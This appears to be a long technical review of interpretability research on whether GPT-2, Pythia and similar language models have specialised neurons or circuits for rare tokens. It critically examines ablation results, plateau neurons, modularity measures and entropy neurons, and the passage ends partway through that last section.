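# Whether language models have specialised circuits for rare inputs

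## What would count as a specialised circuit for rare inputs

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training on billions or trillions of tokens adjusts the network's weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Some tokens appear in the training text more than a billion times, others a few hundred times or less. Models predict the rare ones badly but far better than chance, and it is not obvious how. Training may have dedicated particular neurons or pathways to rare material, or the same ones may process everything. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, has methods for telling these possibilities apart, but researchers use the word "specialised" for findings of very different strength.

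### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design as a series of additions to a running vector, called the residual stream. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The residual stream at that token's position starts as this embedding, and every layer reads the stream and adds to it.

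Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head gives every position up to the current one a weight, takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the current stream. In "The Colosseum is in", a head can carry information from "Colosseum" to the final word. Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, are the best-known kind. The MLP, or feed-forward part, then transforms each position separately. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

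MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …, with nᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream (after a rescaling step), kᵢ is a pattern of input weights, g is a simple nonlinear function and wᵢ is a fixed output vector. Each nᵢ is a neuron whose value reflects how well the stream matches kᵢ and sets how much of wᵢ is added to the stream.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores to probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum, so a researcher can work out how much any one head or MLP added directly to the score for "Rome".

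A standard transformer sends rare tokens through the same layers and residual stream as all other tokens. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, distinguish modularity that designers build into a network from modularity that emerges in training. In a standard transformer, any specialised circuit for rare inputs would have to emerge in training.

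### Why models learn rare tokens poorly

Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) treats the law as a good approximation for many bodies of text. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) found that the 2,500 most frequent words make up about three quarters of two large web corpora. They also trained small models on 30 billion tokens and measured their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct word. With a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens, the loss was 3.8 nats on the frequent words and 10.2 on the 20,000 rarest, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 1 in 47 and 1 in 27,000. Enlarging the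 vocabulary to 196,000 raised the rare-word loss to 11.8, but the overall loss fell because rare words contribute so little to the total.

Some of that gap is unavoidable, since an uncommon word is usually an unlikely one. But rare tokens also get less training. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) estimates the shortfall for input embeddings. A token's embedding receives a gradient, the signal that determines how training changes a weight, only on steps whose batch of text contains the token. If the token makes up a share f of the text, and each of τ steps processes N tokens, the expected total of its squared gradients is at most τ · f · N · G², where G² caps the squared gradient of a single step. This limit is proportional to the token's frequency. The paper applies frequencies from WikiText-103, a corpus of about 120 million tokens, to a training run of 200 billion tokens. A token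 that occurs once in the corpus would come up about 1,660 times in the run, and one that occurs a million times would come up 1.66 billion times. The paper puts the ratio of their gradient signals at one to a million, or one to 100,000 on a more cautious assumption about gradient sizes.

The million-to-one figure compares how often the tokens occur, but the gap in updates is smaller. With batches of 16,384 tokens, the run has about 12.2 million steps. The common token appears about 136 times per batch, so its embedding is updated at practically every step, about 7,400 times as often as the rare token's. The estimate also assumes plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Language models mostly use Adam and similar optimisers, which divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient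 Descent on Language Models* (2024) shows that rare tokens slow plain gradient descent far more than they slow Adam. Finally, the estimate covers only input embeddings. Attention and MLP weights are used for every token, so they keep learning whether or not a particular rare token appears.

In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) argues that Adam also makes models assign too little probability to rare tokens in their output. Training pushes a rare token's score down slightly on the many steps when the token is not the correct answer, and up by a large amount on the few steps when it is. Adam divides each push by a running average of push sizes, which peaks just after the token appears, so the division weakens the upward pushes most. For a close relative of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar calculated that the token's probability settles at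 77% of its true frequency when the interval is as long as the averaging window, and at about 3% when it is ten times as long. In a small model trained on synthetic text, Adam left rare tokens at roughly a fifteenth of their proper probability under one common setting and close to the right value under another. Whether large models show the effect is an open question. With millions of tokens per batch, only extremely rare tokens would be exposed to it.

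All of this concerns rare tokens, but facts and constructions can also be rare. "Mary Cook was born in Reading" contains only ordinary words, but a training corpus might state the fact only once. A construction can also be rare even if its words are common: "a beautiful five days" puts a singular article before a plural noun, which English seldom allows. A rare token has a poorly trained embedding, whereas a rare fact requires the model to link well-trained embeddings, and a rare construction requires it to combine them in an unusual way. A neuron that helps with "Teotihuacan" may therefore not help with the fact about Mary Cook. Studies of rare tokens also use different cut-offs. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, count a token as rare if its frequency is below the 15th percentile, after discarding the very rarest tokens, while Jaiswal and colleagues take the bottom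 three of ten equal bins.

### How researchers test what a component does

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative and measures what the model loses. If setting one neuron to zero leaves a model unable to name a country's capital, the neuron had some part in recalling it. But Hanna and colleagues point out that activations are seldom exactly zero when a model runs normally, so zeroing one may do damage unrelated to its usual role. Many studies instead use the neuron's value on another input or its average value, which changes the residual stream by (average − nᵢ)wᵢ.

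Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves one internal activation, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved value replacing the original. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The comparison doesn't test for features the two prompts share, such as being in English and asking for a location. A study of rarity can likewise swap a rare word for a common one and keep the rest of the sentence fixed.

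Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list, often tens of thousands. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. If a neuron fires on both chemical names and Portuguese, the autoencoder may find a separate feature for each, so that a chemistry text activates only one of them. But rare tokens are also rare in the text the autoencoder learns from, so it may never assign them a feature. Failing to find a feature for a rare token is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one. When a feature does fire on a rare word, researchers still need an ablation or a patch to show that the model uses it.

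Researchers use these tools to look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on one task. Hanna and colleagues say it is generally no more than 5% of the model. A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. A set of components is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour when everything outside it has been ablated. Patching tests a related kind of sufficiency, namely whether restoring one activation brings the behaviour back. A component can be necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the pair by raising the score of "Prize". Corrupting either breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Restoring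 the neuron's output in a corrupted prompt brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output alone does not. Conversely, if either of two heads can do a job, removing one changes little, so both look unnecessary.

Necessity and sufficiency don't show that a component is specialised. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that the whole model is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does. A specialised component must also be *selective*, meaning that it affects rare inputs and has little effect on comparable common ones. Testing for selectivity always involves a comparison, so the reliability of the result depends on the controls.

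### Four claims about specialisation

"The model has specialised parts for rare inputs" can mean any of four things, here in order of increasing strength.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| **Greater effect.** Some components matter more for rare inputs. | Ablating them harms rare inputs much more than matched common ones, and more than ablating random components does. | The difference vanishes with proper controls, or when the cut-off for "rare" moves. |
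| **Joint action.** Those components work together. | Their activations vary together, and ablating the group has an effect that the single ablations do not add up to. | They vary as independently as random neurons, and their effects simply add. |
| **Separate module.** They form a group with its own route. | Links inside the group are much stronger than links to the rest, and particular heads supply it for rare inputs only. | Links are no stronger than in random groups, and the same heads serve all inputs. |
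| **Separate computation.** Rare inputs undergo different processing. | A circuit from rare inputs fails on common ones, and swapping internal activations between them breaks the answer. | Each circuit does the other's work, and the activations are interchangeable. |

Even the weakest claim is easy to get wrong because of how loss depends on probability. A small drop δ in the correct token's score raises the loss by about (1 − p)δ, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The increase is 0.1δ at p = 0.9, but almost δ at p = 1/27,000. If ablating a component lowers every correct token's score equally, the component will therefore seem to matter more for rare tokens, just because the model was less sure of them. A good control uses common tokens that match the rare ones in both probability and task. This concern applies to the plateau neurons of Liu and colleagues, a small group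 in the final layer whose ablation changes rare-token loss unusually strongly.

Joint action is similarly hard to establish. Two neurons' activations can rise and fall together because both neurons respond to the same earlier signal, even if they have no joint effect. Correlated activity is a reason to ablate the whole group and measure the effect, but it can't replace that test.

TIDE, a modified transformer designed by Jaiswal and colleagues, has a separate route built in. It adds memory tables that store vectors for each token, and a learned gate in every layer controls how much of them to let in. In the last layer, the gate gave the tables 47% of the weight for the rarest tenth of tokens and 11% for the most common tenth. An ordinary transformer has no such gate, and the nearest equivalent would be attention heads that send input to the specialised neurons only when a rare token appears.

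Showing that two computations are separate takes more than finding two circuits with different components. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten language tasks in five models and found little overlap, even among the grammatical tasks. Yet the circuits for grammatical tasks performed one another's tasks better than they performed reasoning or factual tasks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial case with two distinct computations by training small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer when given another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six models, and the team's method for finding circuits then detected a difference in function as well as in structure. When a method passes this kind of check, its failure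 to find a difference elsewhere can be stronger evidence that there is none. The method can still miss differences inside a component, because separate computations need not use separate components, and the same neurons might run one procedure for rare words and another for common ones.

### The modular and distributed hypotheses

Liu and colleagues group these possibilities into two hypotheses. The modular hypothesis predicts clustered neurons, dedicated attention routes and all-or-nothing activation. The distributed hypothesis predicts neurons that act together but are scattered through the layer, are reachable through ordinary attention, and specialise by degrees. The modular view is motivated partly by a theory of human memory from McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995). *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* proposed that the brain first stores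 new memories in the hippocampal system, and that the neocortex builds up lasting knowledge through many small changes. By analogy, a language model might need a fast system for storing exceptions alongside a slow one for learning regularities. The distributed view comes from connectionism, the 1980s research programme that explained cognition through networks of simple units, with knowledge spread over many shared connections.

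Connectionists also showed that selective damage can suggest modules that do not exist. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut trained in the 1990s to get from written words to their meanings. Cutting one set of connections hurt performance on abstract words more, and cutting another hurt performance on concrete words more. Neuropsychologists would ordinarily infer two modules from this pattern, but the network had none. Concrete words had more semantic features and so made better use of one set of connections. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* produces apparent dissociations in a network with a single route and argues that they are only the tails of a bell curve. Searching thousands of neurons for those with the largest effect on rare tokens also samples a tail, so the neurons found this way need a second test on fresh text.

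## Neurons in the final layer with the largest effect on rare tokens

Three 2025 papers led by Jing Liu of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris provide the most direct search for neurons that specialise in rare tokens. In May, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) ranked neurons by their effect on rare-token loss and found a small group at the top with larger effects than the general trend predicted. In September, *Distributed Specialization* studied larger models and compared rare tokens with common ones. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) examined whether these neurons form clusters and whether particular attention heads supply their input.

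The models are GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, a family whose training text and intermediate checkpoints are public. All three papers look for specialised neurons only in the last MLP. Its output passes through only a rescaling step before the unembedding, so removing a neuron there has a simple effect on the prediction.

### Ranking neurons by change in loss

The papers use mean ablation, which changes the final residual stream x to

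x̃ = x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ)wᵢ

where nᵢ is the activation of neuron i, n̄ᵢ its average over a reference sample and wᵢ its output vector. The neuron's effect is the average size of the change in loss:

Δloss(i) = average over tokens of |loss(x̃) − loss(x)|

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.2 and its activation just before the word "basalt" is 1.2. Ablation then subtracts (1.2 − 0.2)wᵢ = wᵢ from the stream. If the loss on "basalt" rises from 6.0 to 6.3, that token contributes 0.3. If the loss on another rare token falls from 5.0 to 4.9, that token contributes 0.1, and the neuron's effect is the average of the two, 0.2. The formula uses the absolute change in loss, so a neuron that makes rare tokens harder to predict can rank as high as one that helps. *Emergent Specialization* calls neurons that raise the probability of rare tokens boosting neurons, and those that lower it suppressing neurons.

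The next step is to sort the neurons by effect and plot effect against rank, with both axes logarithmic. Over the middle ranks the points fall close to a straight line, which means that they follow a power law:

log Δloss ≈ −κ log(rank) + β

Here κ is the steepness of the line and β is its height. Extending the line to the top ranks predicts an effect for each neuron there. The excess δ is the logarithm of the observed effect minus the logarithm of the predicted effect. The numbers below are invented and use a fitted line of 0.08 divided by rank.

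| Rank | Observed effect | Predicted effect | Excess δ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.080 | +0.59 | plateau |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.040 | +0.59 | plateau |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.020 | +0.59 | plateau |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | power law |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | power law |
| 32 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 | power law |
| 64 | 0.0002 | 0.00125 | −1.83 | rapid decay |

The word "plateau" is a little misleading because only the excess stays level. The top neurons' effects still halve each time the rank doubles, as they do in the power-law regime.

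In Pythia-410M, Liu and colleagues placed 1.7% of the layer's 4,096 neurons (about 70) in the plateau, about 11% in the power-law regime and 87.4% in the tail. An algorithm that detects abrupt changes in slope finds the border between the power law and the tail. It is less useful for the border between the plateau and the power law, where the slope barely changes, so the size of the plateau depends on where one fits the line. *Distributed Specialization* puts the plateau at around 1% of neurons. Liu finds it among the top 15 to 20 neurons, which would be about 0.3% of the layer in GPT-2 XL.

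Some neurons will always rank highest, so the case for specialisation depends on comparing rare tokens with common ones. Both later papers plot a common-token curve without a plateau, but neither tests whether its difference in shape from the rare-token curve is statistically significant. Liu fitted a line with κ = 1.84 to the common-token curve and found 95% of neurons within 0.1 of it. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons exceeded their line by more than 0.5, or about 65% if the logarithms are natural. The 95% figure alone doesn't rule out a common-token plateau, because the other 5% of GPT-2 XL's final-layer neurons number 320, which could easily include a plateau of 20.

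Some excess at the top of the ranking would also appear by chance, because neurons whose effects are overestimated in the sample move up. This excess would be larger for rare tokens if the sample contains fewer of them. The papers describe a single sample of 25,088 tokens from C4, a large web corpus, and no second test on fresh text.

### Which tokens count as rare

*Emergent Specialization* counts a token as rare if its frequency is below the 50th percentile and a spell-checker accepts it as an English word. *Distributed Specialization* sets the cutoff at the 15th percentile and treats every token above it as common. An English word at the 30th percentile is therefore rare in the first paper and common in the second.

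Liu's paper uses two definitions of rare tokens. The main text returns to the 50th percentile, partly to get groups of equal size. The appendix defines rare tokens as those with fewer than 100 occurrences in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and common tokens as those with more than 10,000. The two definitions cannot select the same tokens, because OpenWebText contains billions of tokens and a word that occurs fewer than 100 times in it would almost never appear in a sample of 25,088.

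Liu and colleagues report that the September results kept the same general pattern at several thresholds, which is somewhat reassuring. But the September paper excludes the very rarest tokens, those below the point where the frequency curve bends sharply, because they behaved erratically from one analysis to the next. The neurons it describes are therefore ones that matter for moderately uncommon tokens. The paper leaves open how models process the rarest tokens, which have the least training and are where a dedicated mechanism would be most interesting to find.

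### Rarity or uncertainty

A neuron that matters whenever the model is unsure will look like a rare-token neuron. The loss is more sensitive at low probabilities, but this alone cannot explain the plateau, because it increases every neuron's effect by a similar factor. On a logarithmic plot, that shifts the whole curve up without changing its shape. Uncertainty would produce a plateau only if it amplified the effects of the top few neurons more than those of the rest.

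*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examined all 3,072 neurons in the final MLP of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Seven of them, which Balogh calls consensus neurons, are active on most ordinary text. When none of the seven is active, the MLP raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average. When all seven are active, it lowers that probability by 0.020. The average effect switches from helpful to harmful between four and five active consensus neurons.

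More consensus neurons tend to be active when the model is more confident. Before the MLP acts, the most likely next token has an average probability of 0.057 when none of the seven is active and 0.249 when all are. Balogh also found five neurons that fire almost in unison on about 11% of tokens and push the prediction towards words such as "the" and "in". Removing these five raises perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by only 0.2% overall, but by 2.4% where few consensus neurons are active. Where many are active, perplexity falls by 0.4%.

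The last layer of at least one small model contains neurons that have most of their influence where prediction is hard. Balogh reports that the pattern holds after controlling for token frequency, though his supporting figures are about confidence. He studied only one model and one kind of text, and did not check whether any of these neurons belong to the plateau. GPT-2 Small was one of the models in *Emergent Specialization*, so the two lists of neurons would be easy to compare.

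Liu matched rare and common tokens on length, part of speech, position in the sentence and, where possible, grammatical role, but not on probability. A rare noun and a common noun can match on all four and still differ greatly in how predictable they are.

The plateau measurement has had little outside testing. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite it as neuron-level support for their results on circuits, but did not repeat it. In a copying task, they found that late MLPs contribute slightly more to uncommon tokens. This is consistent with the last layers playing a greater role for these tokens, but it does not identify specific neurons.

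### Whether the neurons act together

*Distributed Specialization* uses the effective dimension of plateau neurons to argue that they coordinate. The effective dimension of a group of neurons is the number of principal components needed to account for 95% of the variance in their activations over many contexts. Principal components are the combinations of neurons that account for the most variance. A group of 100 neurons needs 95 components if the neurons vary independently and equally, but only one if they all rise and fall together.

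The table gives the effective dimension as a share of the number of neurons. It also gives each group's modularity, a measure of clustering from the same paper.

| Model | Effective dimension: plateau | Effective dimension: random | Modularity: plateau | Modularity: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
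| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The plateau neurons have the lower effective dimension in every model, but coordination is only one possible reason. The calculation uses covariances, so neurons whose activations vary more have more influence on the result. Suppose there are 100 independent neurons, and half of them vary three times as widely as the others. The more variable half accounts for 90% of the variance, and 25 of the others bring the total to 95%, so the effective dimension is 0.75. That is in the middle of the plateau range, even though none of these neurons are coordinated. Plateau neurons are ranked partly by how far their activations stray from the mean, so their variances may well be unusual. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance before the calculation would show whether differences in variance explain the result.

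Direct evidence of co-activation is also mixed. *Emergent Specialization* reports in its main text an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 between the activations of neurons in the same rare-token group, against 0.03 for random neurons. Its appendix instead reports correlations, which are only 0.004 to 0.036 among boosting neurons and 0.011 to 0.052 among suppressing neurons. Even at 0.052, one neuron's activity accounts for less than 0.3% of the variance in another's. In GPT-2 Large, random neurons correlate at 0.012, slightly more than either specialised group.

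The two sets of figures may both be right, because a correlation subtracts each neuron's mean and a cosine similarity does not. Two neurons that are usually positive will have a high cosine similarity even if they vary independently. If each neuron's mean is 0.83 times its standard deviation, the expected similarity between independent neurons is

0.83² / (1 + 0.83²) ≈ 0.41

which is the reported value. On this reading, the 0.41 shows that the neurons have sizeable average activations and says little about whether they respond together. The paper also describes rare-token neurons as avoiding activation alongside other neurons. The appendix puts those correlations between −0.004 and 0.006, which is no relationship in either direction.

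The averages in the appendix could understate the relationship among the highest-ranked neurons. They use groups of 50 boosting and 50 suppressing neurons, but the plateau in Pythia-410M has only about 70 neurons, so some of those averaged must come from further down the ranking. The weights provide slightly better evidence than the activations. In all five models, suppressing neurons have more similar weight vectors than random neurons do, with average cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.17, compared with 0.01 to 0.09.

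None of these statistics measures how the neurons act together. Measuring that requires removing them as a group. Balogh divided 20 neurons in GPT-2 Small into three sets. Removing one set at a time changed perplexity by +0.2%, +1.3% and −0.3%, which adds up to 1.2%, but removing all 20 neurons together raised it by 2.1%. The larger increase suggests that the sets partly compensate for one another. The Liu papers report effects for single neurons but not for the whole plateau.

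A ranking based on single ablations can also miss important neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions do not change. With most other neurons in the same six layers switched off, removing any one of the six left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, almost unchanged from its starting value. Removing two particular neurons together raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. Single ablations would have made all six look dispensable. If a model handles some rare tokens through similarly redundant groups, the neurons in those groups would be in the long tail.

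### Whether the neurons form a module

To look for modules, the papers treat each plateau neuron as a point in a network and link neurons whose activations are related. An algorithm then divides the network into communities, choosing the division with the highest modularity:

Q = (1/2m) × sum of (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) over pairs in the same community

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between neurons i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of neuron i's links, and m is the total for the whole network. The subtracted term is the link strength expected by chance. A high Q means the neurons form groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

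The results conflict. Liu found modularity of 0.03 to 0.05 in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.04 for random neurons, and 0.07 to 0.11 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.09. None of the differences was close to significant. In *Distributed Specialization*, as the table above shows, plateau neurons score higher than random ones in all five models, and about twice as high in the three Pythia models. *Distributed Specialization* calls the pattern inconsistent because the difference is significant only in Pythia-2.8B. But if the groups did not differ and the five results were independent, plateau neurons would score higher in all five models only one time in 32. The results are not fully independent, because models from one family share their training data, but the consistency is still some evidence of a difference. The paper's text attributes the first two Pythia results to the 70M and 410M models, while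 the table lists them under 1B and 1.4B.

GPT-2 XL has very different scores in the two papers, most likely because they define links differently. *Distributed Specialization* uses mutual information, which captures any statistical dependence between two neurons. Liu uses correlations and drops those weaker than 0.1, even though the average correlations in the May appendix were well below that level.

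A more basic problem is that the network contains only plateau neurons. Its modularity therefore shows whether the plateau splits into smaller groups, while the modular hypothesis is about whether the plateau stands apart from the rest of the layer. If 20 neurons had equally strong links to one another and no links to anything else, they would be a perfect module, yet the best division would leave them in a single community, for which Q is exactly zero. A low score is therefore compatible with a tight module, and a high score would suggest several small ones. To test for separation, the network has to include the layer's other neurons.

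The papers' conclusion that plateau neurons are "spatially distributed" has a similar weakness. Neurons in an MLP have index numbers but no locations. Shuffling all 4,096 of them in Pythia-410M would not change the function the model computes, as long as each neuron's input and output weights moved together. The community analysis does not use the index numbers, so "distributed" can only mean that the algorithm found no strong clusters of activity.

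Shilov and colleagues carried out a much fuller test, though not for rare tokens. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five most influential neurons in every layer they studied, then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They searched this network for communities and removed each candidate to see whether the prediction changed. They also kept the community and removed nearly everything else in the same MLP layers to see whether the prediction survived. For the six "an" neurons, removal gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping them with four general-purpose neurons gave 0.053. Communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts.

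That result weakens the assumption that language models have no small functional groups. It is weaker evidence about the plateau, because the team left out Llama's last two layers, where influence is spread over more neurons even for a single prompt. The communities they found also handle frequent tasks, such as grammatical agreement and closing brackets. Shilov and colleagues speculate that setting neurons aside for one function uses up capacity, and that this is worthwhile for computations the model performs often. If so, rare tokens would be poor candidates for a module of their own. The team did not test this idea, and they note that their method finds frequent behaviours more easily.

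### Whether attention routes rare tokens to them

Even if the neurons are scattered, certain attention heads could send them information only when a rare token is due. Liu first compared where heads attend for rare and for common tokens. The patterns correlated at 0.89, and attention was about equally concentrated in both cases. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfectly even attention and approaches 1 when one position gets everything, was 0.34 for rare tokens and 0.32 for common tokens.

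*Distributed Specialization* reports the same correlation, the same two coefficients and the same margins of error despite using a different cut-off, so it is safest to treat the two results as one measurement. One would expect a high correlation anyway, because many heads put much of their attention weight on the first position of the text, whatever comes later. Balogh found that the most important head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small puts 45% of its weight there. A head can move different information for two tokens with the same attention pattern, because its output also depends on the vectors it reads.

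A model predicts a token from the position before it, so a route that helps to predict "basalt" would have to be active before "basalt" appears. Attention at the rare token's own position is evidence about how the model processes the word once it is in the input, which is a separate process from predicting it.

The second test removed heads and measured the activation of plateau neurons.

| What Liu removed | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 XL |
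|---|---|---|
| The head with the largest effect | −7.8% | −8.2% |
| A random head | −7.1% | −7.4% |
| All heads in a layer | −42.1% | −45.3% |
| A component other than attention | −1.3% | −1.1% |

Removing the most influential head has barely more effect than removing a random one, which is good evidence against a single head supplying the plateau but weaker evidence against several heads supplying it. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each layer, and if five of them carried the same signal, removing any one would change little. Removing all 25 cannot show whether five or all of them carried the signal.

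The experiment also lacks the most important comparison, between plateau neurons and other neurons. Liu measured only plateau neurons, but attention feeds every neuron in the layer, so removing all the heads might also lower the activation of ordinary neurons by 45%. A head would be evidence for routing if removing it affected plateau neurons more than other neurons, and if that difference were larger before rare tokens than before common ones. The experiment could not have detected such a head, so failing to find one is little evidence that none exists.

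Some details of the procedure are hard to reconcile. The main text of *No Clustering, No Routing* places the ablations in the layers before the final MLP, while its appendix gives layers 20 to 30. Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, and layers 20 to 30 are in the middle of GPT-2 XL's 48. In *Distributed Specialization*, the heads chosen for their influence had slightly smaller effects than random heads in all five models, so the selection evidently did not work as intended. A NeurIPS abstract by Liu and colleagues describes drops of 7–8% and 42–45% as effects on performance, but the figures in the full paper are for neuron activation. A 45% fall in activation could mean a much larger or smaller change in the model's predictions.

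### Weight spectra and emergence during training

The last line of evidence comes from the neurons' weights. Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization, a theory that Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed for whole weight matrices, links good training to a particular pattern in a matrix's eigenvalues. These numbers show how much of the weights' variation lies along each of a set of independent directions. In a heavy-tailed pattern, a few directions account for far more than the rest. The Hill exponent α summarises the pattern from the k largest eigenvalues:

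α = 1 / (average of log(λᵢ/λₖ))

where λᵢ is the i-th largest eigenvalue and λₖ the smallest of those included. Eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give an α of about 0.96. Eigenvalues of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1 give about 7.4. Lower values mean heavier tails.

*Emergent Specialization* reports exponents of 1.57 to 4.30 for its boosting and suppressing groups and 6.37 to 9.33 for random neurons. This large gap appears in all five models, making it the most consistent result in the three papers. What it means is less clear, because the paper treats values below 2 as the usual sign of specialisation, and only three of its ten rare-token groups fall below 2, all of them suppressing groups in GPT-2 models. Each exponent is also estimated from at most 50 eigenvalues, since each group has only 50 neurons.

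Selection could account for part of the gap. Neurons with long weight vectors tend to have large effects on the loss, so choosing neurons by effect may pick out a few with exceptionally large weights. Those few would produce large eigenvalues whatever the neurons do. Random neurons with weight vectors of the same lengths would be a better control. They would also show whether the heavy tail comes from weight vectors pointing in similar directions, which would be more interesting.

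Pythia's checkpoints are public, so Liu and colleagues could follow the plateau as it developed. Early in training, the top neurons lie on the power-law line. Later the first few rise above it, and by the end the excess extends to a log rank of about 3, or roughly the top 20 neurons if the logarithm is natural. The gap in Hill exponents also opens after an initial period. Training therefore produces the plateau. But the May paper tracks only rare tokens, so it doesn't show that neurons for rare tokens differentiate later or more sharply than those for common tokens.

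The paper suggests that the border between the power law and the tail may be like a phase transition in physics, because the slope of the curve changes abruptly there. This remains an analogy, and a sudden bend in a ranked list could equally mean that the layer contains two populations of neurons, some with real influence on these tokens and many with almost none.

### Which of the four claims survives

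The papers acknowledge several of these limits. *Emergent Specialization* notes that it covers only the final MLP and next-token prediction, and that a change in loss is a rough proxy for what a neuron contributes. Liu describes the findings as "correlational", warns that ablation can overlook redundancy, and leaves open whether the findings extend beyond GPT-2 and Pythia. *Distributed Specialization* adds that nobody has tested whether plateau neurons matter for practical tasks such as answering questions. It still concludes firmly that models process rare tokens through distributed coordination and have no separate modules for them.

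The evidence supports only the weakest of the four claims, that some neurons have a greater effect on rare tokens. In several GPT-2 and Pythia models, a small share of final-layer neurons has an unusually large effect on the loss for less common tokens, and the curves for common tokens show no matching group. Even this claim is provisional until someone repeats the comparison with common tokens that are equally hard to predict. Joint action is plausible, but the correlations are very weak and the papers do not ablate the plateau as a group. The tests for a separate module could not have found one, so they are not evidence against it. The papers do not establish separate computation because all three measure how much neurons matter, and a neuron can matter more for rare tokens while doing exactly what it does for common ones.

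## Neurons and features tied to single tokens or to token frequency

A neuron can have a large effect on rare tokens without responding to rarity, so it could be mistaken for part of a rare-token mechanism. Some neurons shift the scores of the whole vocabulary at once, which changes the loss most when the correct token is unlikely. Others respond to one particular token, which may or may not be rare.

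### Neurons that adjust the whole vocabulary

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons, two groups of final-layer neurons that change how confident a model is.

An entropy neuron has a long output vector that points almost entirely in directions the unembedding ignores. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding multiplies about a dozen of them by nearly zero. Adding a vector in those directions therefore barely changes any token's score directly. It works through the final normalisation, called LayerNorm, which divides the stream by the standard deviation of its entries. Leaving out constant terms, the score of token t is

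score(t) = (uₜ · x) / σ(x)

where uₜ is the token's row of the unembedding, x the final residual stream and σ(x) its standard deviation. An entropy neuron raises σ(x) and leaves uₜ · x almost unchanged. If σ(x) doubles, every score halves. The tokens keep their order, but their probabilities move closer together.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablating each neuron twice, once normally and once with σ(x) held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two effects on the loss did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding σ(x) fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The share of the effect that depends on σ(x) is about 80% in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very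 large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

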